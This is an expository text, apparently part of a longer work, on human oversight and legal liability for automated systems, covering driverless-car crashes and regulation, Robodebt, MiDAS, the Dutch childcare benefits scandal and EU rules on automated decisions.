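*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tempe crash to argue that companies and courts often make the human a scapegoat for bad design. It models the human as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can consult. A question to the human counts as "real" only if the answer can change the result in some way other than stopping the program. The model gives three types of human involvement.

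| Type | What the human can do | Example: planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine continue or stop it | Accept or reject a single route |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the result | Choose one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions, often with no fixed limit, as the machine works | Help decide the timing, stops and type of route |

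In mathematical terms, the machine in trivial monitoring computes a total function whose result does not depend on the human. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into one question and outputs the human's answer. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine can use each of the human's answers in its later calculations.

These types are separate from whether a human is in or on the loop. A clerk who must approve every card block is in the loop, but if the clerk can only say yes or no, the job is still trivial monitoring.

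Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures into five classes, and find all five in the Tempe case:

- Machine: the software did not recognise a pedestrian.
- Workflow: Uber expected constant readiness from the operator, but the alarm gave her only 0.2 seconds.
- Interface: the set-up allowed her to watch a video.
- Human: she was not paying attention.
- Outside circumstances: the law did not hold Uber accountable.

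Only one of these failures was the operator's own, but that count does not show how serious each failure was. The criticism of the law is also too strong, since Uber settled with the family and lost its permission to test in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues warn against scapegoating but make an exception for people who were seriously negligent. Watching television while supervising a car at 45 mph could well qualify, so their main example may fall under that exception.

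Chiodo and colleagues are more persuasive on how easy it is to assign blame. If all a person can do is press "stop", investigators can easily see that they did not press it, but if the person and the machine exchange dozens of questions and answers, it is much harder to tell which one caused the harm. The person who is easiest to blame may therefore be the one with the least influence. The paper generally favours more interaction, which also reveals more about how the machine reached its result, but there is no time for questions when a car is about to hit someone.

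### Did the operator deserve the blame?

There is a strong case for blaming Vasquez. She had accepted a paid job watching the road, had completed at least three weeks of training, and was not allowed to use a phone while working. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view and that the streetlights were bright enough. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The late alarm is a poor excuse, because Vasquez's job was to look for danger herself.

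In her defence, decades of research on vigilance have found that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and she had completed the same route 73 times. But complacency is a better excuse for letting her mind wander than for choosing to play a television show. The show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain her choice, though months of uneventful trips may have convinced her that watching was safe.

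Vasquez's fault does not reduce Uber's. The company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If operators had been distracted on 1% of those trips, 500 trips would have had no effective supervision. Each operator could sincerely promise to pay attention, but Uber had good reason to expect that some would get distracted. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking enabled, and installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds.

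Vasquez is therefore only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. She had enough control to prevent the death, so it was fair to blame her for failing to do so, but not to treat her failure as the whole explanation.

### When blame is fair

Blaming someone for not stopping a machine is fair only if they had a working way to stop it and were allowed to use it. Vasquez had a brake pedal, but managers in some Polish job centres banned advisers from overriding the algorithm.

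For blame to be fair, the person must also have been able to tell that something was wrong, either by looking or from a warning they could understand. The Therac-25's technicians had only a false message on a screen. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of alarms, but the reading that mattered was misleading. It would be fair to blame the remote assistant who misjudged the Austin school bus only if the image was clear enough.

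The warning must also leave enough time for an ordinary trained person to notice it, decide what to do and act. Designers should measure this time after a long uneventful period, because people react more slowly then than in a test they are expecting. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late to be useful. Two to four seconds with a clear view is probably enough for someone watching the road, but it leaves little margin for a brief lapse in attention.

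Finally, people have to be able to keep doing the job for a whole shift. Uber told operators to keep a foot over the brake and their hands hovering above the wheel, and let them drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. An operator who lost concentration in the fourth hour would deserve much less blame than Vasquez, who had been driving for about 45 minutes.

An employer can test whether a job meets these conditions by staging emergencies on a closed track, late in a shift and without warning. If a fifth of its trained operators react too late, it knows the job is too hard. If the employer changes nothing and an operator then misses a real emergency in the same way, most of the blame belongs to the managers who saw the results.

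## How the law assigns liability when no one is in control

A court can order a company to pay for an injury even if nobody deserves blame for it, as long as the law sets out in advance who pays when a machine does harm. The maker of the eye-screening software voluntarily accepted liability for the software's performance. Legislators can impose the same duty on companies that do not volunteer, using several methods that differ mainly in what the injured person has to prove.

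### One injury under six rules

Suppose an empty driverless taxi hits a woman at a crossing on a wet evening and breaks her leg, costing her $100,000. The company that runs the taxi also wrote its software. An update the week before had made the software worse at recognising people with umbrellas, but neither she nor her lawyer knows that.

| Rule | Who answers | What she must prove | What may be hard to prove |
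|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Someone took too little care, and this caused her injury | Which decision was careless |
| Liability for employees | The employer | An employee wronged her while working | That any employee was involved |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | The car had a defect, which caused her injury | That the software had a defect |
| Strict liability for running the car | The operator or owner | The car caused her injury | Little, if the car hit her |
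| Compulsory insurance, as in Britain | The insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | Whether software or a person was driving |
| A licence that the state can withdraw | The company, to a regulator | Nothing, but she receives nothing | That the car is dangerous, which the regulator has to show |

Negligence is the usual rule. In California it covers injuries that people cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains. The woman might argue that a careful company would have tested the update on pedestrians with umbrellas. But the company holds the test records, and an expert who examines the neural network will find mostly numbers. If the company tested the update thoroughly and the fault did not show up, she gets no compensation.

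An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer itself took every care. This rule would help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car if a remote assistant had carelessly told the car that the crossing was clear. Otherwise, there is no employee whose conduct she can complain about. Courts could extend the rule to machines by asking whether a person who drove like that would have been careless. She would then need to show only how the car moved, perhaps with a passer-by's video, and not how its software worked. That test is harder to apply to work that no person does, such as choosing posts for a billion people.

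A product liability claim requires proof of a defect, though not of carelessness, and one crash does not prove a defect, because even a very safe car will sometimes hit someone. The result depends on how safe the law requires the car to be. If the car only has to be safer than the average driver, a company with Waymo's record could win almost every case. The British government's draft safety principles would instead require cars to be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* calls a materially higher standard than the average driver. If courts used that standard, the woman could win by showing that an attentive driver would have seen her.

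Under strict liability for running the car, the woman does not have to prove that the taxi was defective. Germany already applies this rule to the keepers of ordinary cars, who generally have to pay for injuries their cars cause even if nobody drove badly. She only has to show that the taxi hit her, although the company may pay less if she was partly at fault. Causation can still be hard to prove. A driver who crashes while steering around a stopped robotaxi would have a weaker case, because the robotaxi did not touch anything.

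Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people whom a self-driving car injures, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Any argument about the software is therefore left to the insurer rather than the injured person, and the insurer can afford experts and may have handled similar claims. The insurer still needs to know whether a person or the car was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to the car's data as one of the most significant unsettled issues for insurers.

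Withdrawing a licence can prevent another injury, though it does not compensate anyone. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a woman along a street.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by the same date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

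The injured woman would still have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect injured her, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use injured her.

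She may still find the evidence too complex to use. If proving her case would be excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once she shows it is likely. This rule should help most in countries whose courts normally demand something closer to certainty. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles Matthias's argument about learning machines. They are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control. The company's own ignorance is not enough. A simple track test with an umbrella could have revealed the taxi's fault, so the defence should fail here. It might succeed for a fault that was harder to discover, although member states may pass or keep laws that remove the defence.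 Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if its own update caused it.

The directive also deals with some practical obstacles to holding anyone accountable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the woman can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If several companies are liable, she can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. A third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, Tesla was liable for only about a third of the compensation.

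The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A traveller who has to pay for a hotel because a fraud filter blocked her card cannot claim under the directive, and neither can an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. They have to rely on other laws, such as those on contracts, data protection or equal treatment.

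The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that might have helped people such as rejected job applicants when someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU has therefore made it easier to prove a claim for a broken leg than for a rejected job application, although opaque software causes the same difficulty in both.

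### "The AI did it" is not a defence in California

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, Public.Law). The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which this defence had worked. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02.

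Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The taxi company cannot defend itself by saying that the car acted by itself, but it can argue that no one could have foreseen what the car did. The injured woman still has to prove every part of her case. AB 316 is useful because it prevents a bad argument from spreading, but it does not make anyone liable who was not liable before.

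### Who gets the ticket

When a police officer writes a ticket for a moving violation, it goes to the driver, who pays a fine and may lose their licence after several offences. If the car has no driver, there may be nobody the officer can charge. The Miami Herald reports that driverless cars in California had been breaking traffic rules without penalty, and quotes a state official who called this a "gap".

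Sending the ticket to the company does not fully solve the problem. A fine large enough to worry a driver is trivial for a company with thousands of cars, and penalties based on the number of offences work badly for fleets. Suppose a state suspends the licence of anyone who commits four offences in a year, and an ordinary driver commits one every 50,000 miles. A fleet that offends at the same rate and drives four million miles a week would commit 80 offences in its first week, and would lose its licence despite driving no worse than the ordinary driver. If the state counted each car's offences separately, few cars would reach four, even if one software fault had caused all 80. A regulator needs to know the number of offences per mile and whether they share a cause.

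California now lets police give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the procedure, which began on 1 July 2026, in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company representative. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was putting people in danger. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

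The notice itself carries no fine. It starts an investigation, after which the DMV decides what the company must fix, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV can act against the company's permit. This suits software better than a ticket does, because one notice can lead to a correction in every car. But the DMV learns only about violations that an officer saw and chose to report, and it relies on the company to forward the notice. The DMV could periodically compare the notices it receives with police records.

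Texas used to treat the owner of the driving system as the operator of a driverless car under traffic law. *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, makes the driving system itself the operator. Because software cannot pay a fine, police send the citation to the car's owner or, if the car belongs to an authorised commercial service, to the company that holds the authorisation. This works for a robotaxi company that can change its software or stop its cars, but it is less fair to a private buyer, who would get tickets for software mistakes that only the manufacturer can correct.

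Commercial driverless services in Texas have needed a state authorisation since 28 May 2026. It is free and does not expire, and the applicant must acknowledge in writing that its cars can obey traffic law. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says the state can suspend an authorisation if a car's operation has caused serious injury or is likely to, but will probably not act in lesser cases. It is unclear how this applies to a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because one such violation is unlikely to injure a child, but a fleet that keeps committing them may well injure one eventually.

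### Britain names the company in advance

Britain has gone furthest in deciding who is responsible for driverless cars before they are common. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each car the government authorises must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the car drives and can face sanctions if the car breaks traffic law. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that the government can order a company that breaches the Act's requirements to make amends to road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". That might help a driver who is stuck behind a stalled robotaxi but has no injury to sue over.

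When a car is driving itself, a person who is in a position to take control but has not done so is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity does not cover the person's condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk could still commit an offence by being in charge of the car. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or people who tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it should not.

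The most important limit is that once the car asks the person to take over, their immunity lasts only until the time allowed for the handover runs out. Whether this is fair depends on how much time they get. If it is too short for someone who was legitimately reading a book, the Act would put that person in a moral crumple zone, because they would face prosecution for driving they had no real chance to correct.

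Little of this applies yet. The government hopes to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, and in October 2026 the safety principles still needed Parliament's approval. From 7 January 2027, new rules will make it an offence to market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised it as an automated vehicle. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). Drivers who wrongly believe that their car can drive itself may also think they are immune.

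The part of the Act that allows permits for driverless passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process by 4 September. Uber and the software company Wayve opened the city's first robotaxi service on 3 September, using ordinary private hire licences. These require a licensed driver at the wheel, who stays legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving. The Act is meant to relieve the driver of this responsibility, but drivers in the London service will keep it until driverless permits are in use.

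### Does strict liability slow down safer machines?

Companies that pay for every injury their machines cause may charge more or delay their products. If the machines are safer than people, more people die because of the delay. This is a reasonable objection to making companies pay for every injury, but its strength depends on how much safer the machines are.

Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over a certain distance and have to pay only for the 60 that involved carelessness. At $100,000 per injury, they owe $6 million. Under strict liability, a driverless fleet has to pay for every injury it causes. If it causes 20 over the same distance, it owes $2 million, so strict liability does not put it at a disadvantage. If it causes 70, it owes $7 million, more than the human drivers, even though it causes 30% fewer injuries.

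Let *r* be the number of injuries the machine causes as a share of the number human drivers cause, and *q* the share of human-caused injuries for which drivers must pay. Strict liability penalises a safer machine only if *r* is between *q* and 1. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so it is probably well below that range. A newer company might be inside it, and a small one could go bankrupt after a few expensive claims unless it can buy insurance. Legislators can remove the disadvantage by applying strict liability to human-driven cars too. A safer machine then always costs less in compensation, if the injuries are equally serious.

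Strict liability can also speed up improvements. Suppose extra tests cost $1 million and would prevent 15 injuries costing $100,000 each. A company that must pay for every injury it causes saves $500,000 by running the tests. Under negligence, it may skip the tests if no other company runs them, because a court could decide that it took ordinary care. Strict liability is therefore a better rule for driverless cars, at least where the machine is already much safer than a person.

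### When paying is cheaper than fixing the problem

A company may also treat compensation and fines as ordinary expenses. California's SB 1246, signed on 30 September 2026 after driverless cars obstructed emergency crews, illustrates the risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to send a technician at once when a car blocks traffic or emergency services ask for help. From 1 July 2028, cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to meet these duties, and up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician.

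Suppose a company could prevent 100 such obstructions a year by spending $3 million on extra technicians. The $10,000 penalties would cost it at most $1 million, so it would save money by letting its cars block ambulances. If it earns $50 million a year and the obstructions create a 10% chance of losing its permit for a year, the expected loss is another $5 million, and hiring the technicians is cheaper. But the threat of suspension works only if companies believe it, and a regulator may hesitate to suspend a service that prevents injuries overall. Regulators therefore also need smaller sanctions, such as banning the cars from certain streets or at certain hours.

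Compensation also does not explain why an accident happened. Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family did not reveal what had gone wrong, but the NTSB's investigation did. Strict liability and compulsory insurance may even make explanations rarer, because a claimant who does not have to prove a defect has less reason to look for one. Legislators can require the insurer to pay at once and a public body with access to the company's records to find the cause and publish it. This would be better than denying injured people quick payment in order to get more investigations. The public body could not investigate every injury, so it would have to choose the most serious accidents and those that seem to share a cause.

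### Why every rule needs records

All these rules depend on what the machine recorded. In Britain, an occupant who claims immunity has to prove they were the user-in-charge at the time, and without a record of when the system was on, they may have only their own word as evidence. The European Union's directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence it has, which doesn't help if the company recorded nothing. Texas avoids part of this problem by requiring a recording device in every driverless car.

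A useful record of the woman's accident would include the software version, what the sensors detected, how the software classified her, when the car braked and any messages between the car and a remote assistant. It might show that the software mistook her for a signpost, but not why. To find the cause, investigators need reports from the whole fleet, because no victim could discover a pattern from a single accident. If 5% of the pedestrians the cars meet carry umbrellas, but 12 of the 40 they hit were carrying one, umbrellas are six times as common among the pedestrians hit as among all those the cars meet.

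SB 1246 will require companies to send the DMV quarterly records of crashes, obstructions and company response times, and the DMV will publish summary figures for each manufacturer. These figures should help a city show that a company has failed repeatedly, which courts must consider when they set a penalty. Published reports are less useful if companies can remove the important parts, as Tesla does in its federal crash reports.

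Companies also have to keep their records long enough for injured people to use them as evidence. Under the EU directive, people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. If a company deletes its data after six months, the evidence may be gone before the victim finds a lawyer. Keeping everything for ten years would be expensive and would mean storing images of many passers-by uninvolved in any accident, so a sensible rule would require companies to keep only the data from the minutes around a crash, a complaint or an emergency stop.

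Finally, the record may contain evidence against the company that keeps it. A regulator could require the company to send a copy to an independent body immediately after a crash, before anyone knows who was at fault. Courts could also presume a defect when a legally required record is missing, so that a company does not benefit from losing it.

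## The claim to a decision by a human being

Governments use automated systems to decide who receives public money and who has to pay it back. In Australia and Michigan, such systems wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. One response is to build more accurate systems. Another is to argue that people are entitled to have a human being decide these matters, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

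### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records income for the whole year. From July 2015 the government's Robodebt scheme compared the two. If they did not match, it often divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year, that income is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the student seems to have been overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$2,600. Yet the student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging is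 unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. He singled out students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Staff used to check a mismatch with the person's employer, but Robodebt required the recipient to find the payslips and used the average if they did not. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, notes that the scheme pursued overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some people therefore needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

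Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero, according to a summary of the commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's final report in 2023 called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

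Robodebt's computers did the arithmetic correctly, using a rule that people chose and kept using for years after others had questioned whether it was legal. A clerk who had to apply the same rule by hand would have produced the same debts more slowly. A clerk who was free to phone the employer might have avoided them.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people who had received benefits had committed fraud. The agency had been short of money since the 2008 recession, and auditors had found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's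 *State review* (2016).

One cause was a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. Claimants who sued the people behind the system described how it sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer used, and found them guilty of fraud if they did not reply within ten days. Some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars.

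The 93% covers only the cases in that first review. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a larger review found MiDAS had been wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases it decided alone, and the agency had been wrong in 44% of 22,589 cases with some human involvement. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference. But staff were involved in thousands of wrong fraud accusations, so requiring a human signature is not enough. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that staff now have to review every fraud accusation, and that a lawyer was still hearing every day from people with similar problems.

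### The Dutch officials

In the Netherlands, officials took part in the decisions and the harm was at least as bad. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. A parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of their share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or marriages.

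From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for officials to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used nationality as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why it had flagged a particular family. The officials were in the loop, but they could not question the reasons for a flag because they did not know them.

The model was only part of the problem. The authority began treating parents harshly years before it used the model, and believed that the law required it to reclaim everything. The highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

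Anyone who wants a human to decide therefore has to say what the human should contribute.

### What people may be owed besides accuracy

The systems in Australia and Michigan made so many mistakes that a more accurate machine would have prevented most of the harm. To test whether people are owed anything besides accuracy, suppose that the best officials get 5% of benefit decisions wrong and a machine gets 1% wrong. Over 100,000 decisions, the officials make 5,000 mistakes and the machine makes 1,000. Anyone who wants the officials to decide needs a reason that justifies 4,000 extra mistakes.

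One reason for a human decision is that people want to be heard. Hearing them can make decisions more accurate, because a claimant may know something that is not in the file, such as that a former employer reported the wrong dates. A machine could accept that information too, but the American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people also care about having a say for its own sake, and accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair. A form that nobody reads does not seem to give someone a say, however well software processes the answers. This supports a right to speak to a person who can change the result, but that person need not decide every case, since most people whose claims succeed have no complaint.

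People need reasons to check a decision, correct their mistakes and plan what to do next. A machine that applies written rules can show how it reached a decision more exactly than most officials can. Robodebt could have shown each person how it divided their income by 26, and many would have spotted the error at once. A statistical model is harder to explain. The accurate explanation may be that people with similar records often turned out to owe money, which doesn't tell an innocent person what they supposedly did wrong. Officials can also hide their real reasons, or not know them, but a judge can question an official and demand a better answer. The need for reasons is therefore a stronger objection to opaque software, and to officials who rely on it, than to automation in general.

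Mercy is hard to automate. Suppose a mother misses the deadline for a claim because her child is in intensive care, and the rules allow no exceptions. An automated system would be correct to reject her claim under those rules, and the rejection would not raise its error rate, which counts only departures from the rules. A human official might accept the claim anyway. Programmers can add an exception for sick children, but they cannot list every circumstance that would make a rule cruel, so someone has to be able to decide that a rule should not apply.

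The objection to mercy is that officials may reserve it for people they like. If they excuse 30% of late claims from people born in the country and 10% of equally good ones from immigrants, the immigrants would be better off with the machine. An agency can reduce this danger by making officials record each exception and by comparing how they treat different groups. It can also turn common exceptions into rules, so that people who qualify for them don't depend on an official's sympathy. But it would still need someone to decide unusual cases.

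Some people object that a machine's decision treats them as a thing, whether or not the decision is correct. European law has long reflected this concern about dignity. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of a person's conduct on automated processing. The objection is weak for routine decisions. Few people feel degraded when a cash machine refuses to pay out from an empty account, and some would rather deal with a computer than with a contemptuous clerk. The objection is stronger when the decision condemns someone. MiDAS calculated overpayments, but it also determined that people had lied. Many people feel that only someone who could understand why a person might lie, or make an honest mistake, should make that accusation, and they raise the same objection even more strongly against machines that kill.

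Dignity does not settle the matter even there, because false accusations are also degrading and the officials in the example would make more of them. A sensible compromise is for a machine to report that the figures don't match and a person to decide whether anyone committed fraud.

Finally, people need to be able to contest a decision. This is the best reason to involve a person even when the machine is more accurate, because people who have been wronged are more likely to complain. Suppose the machine decides 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong, and that 300 of the people it wronged appeal, along with 990 of the other 99,000. The machine was wrong in 23% of the appealed cases, compared with 1% overall. The illustrative reviewer from earlier corrects 30% of wrong decisions and overturns 1% of right ones. That reviewer would correct 300 errors and introduce 990 by checking every case, but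 would correct 90 and introduce about 10 by checking only the appeals. Appellants can also supply new evidence, which should raise the number of corrections.

### Huq's case against a general right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that none of the usual reasons justifies a general right to have a human decide. He examines arguments based on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need to treat each case individually, and harm to others.

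In much of his argument, he compares machines with real officials instead of ideal ones. Like machines, officials judge people by generalising from earlier cases. They often decide from a file without meeting anyone, and nobody can check their reasoning directly. If people have no general right to a careful, sympathetic official, it is odd to give them a right to a human official who may be neither.

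Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A fraud score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it rates 80% likely to be fraudulent really are. The right would address discrimination and unfair procedures as well as errors. MiDAS would have failed the calibration test, so Huq's right could have protected its victims without requiring a human to decide every case.

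However, calibration describes a group. If a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, 20 of every 100 people who receive it are innocent, and the score remains calibrated even if the agency punishes all 100. Those 20 need someone or something to consider their evidence of innocence. A falsely accused claimant also cannot tell whether the system is badly calibrated. In Michigan, the evidence of bad calibration came from auditors, journalists and a review of thousands of cases. A public body with access to the records would therefore have to enforce Huq's right, and individual appeals would still be necessary.

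Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be liable to be judged. A machine cannot become a defendant as a juror can, and making it more accurate would not change that. The argument fits a jury better than a welfare office, though, because a well-paid official may never expect to claim benefits.

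Huq argues persuasively that a right to a human decision on everything would be a mistake. It would do nothing for most people, and the extra errors would harm some of them. His argument is weaker against a narrower right that would let people who face an accusation, or who could lose the money they live on, put their case to a person who can change the result. European law already contains something close to this narrower right.

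### Article 22 and its exceptions

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. Suppose a bank's software refuses an online loan application. A court would work through these questions:

1. **Is the effect serious enough?** The decision must have a legal effect, such as ending a benefit, or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. A poor film recommendation would not count.
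2. **Did software decide alone?** A bank cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk click "refuse" without considering the case.
3. **Does an exception apply?** The bank may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented.
4. **What can the applicant demand?** If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give their side and contest the refusal. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. There are stricter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

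Article 22 of the GDPR usually gives people a right to human intervention only after a decision has been made. Its exceptions are broad enough for banks and insurers to automate many decisions.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed one loophole in the rule in the SCHUFA credit-scoring case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would escape the rule because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score. A lender that rejects 99% of applicants below a certain score clearly relies on it strongly enough, but one that rejects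 70% might not.

Another ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned a customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for instance that they would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

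Dutch judges have also examined what a human reviewer does. Four Uber drivers sued after the company's software flagged them for suspected fraud and Uber closed their accounts. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

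The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers stronger protection, the right to have a human being make any decision to suspend or close their accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

### Article 14 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

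Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not entitle anyone to a human decision, because having a person monitor the system may be enough to satisfy it. It also applies only to AI, and the Act's preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written by people. Article 14 therefore might not have covered Robodebt, which only had to divide annual income by 26. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers simple software as well as AI.

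The EU is now changing both laws through the Digital Omnibus package, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part on AI has been in effect since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It delays the duties for many high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Article 14 will therefore not apply to hiring and benefits systems until December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

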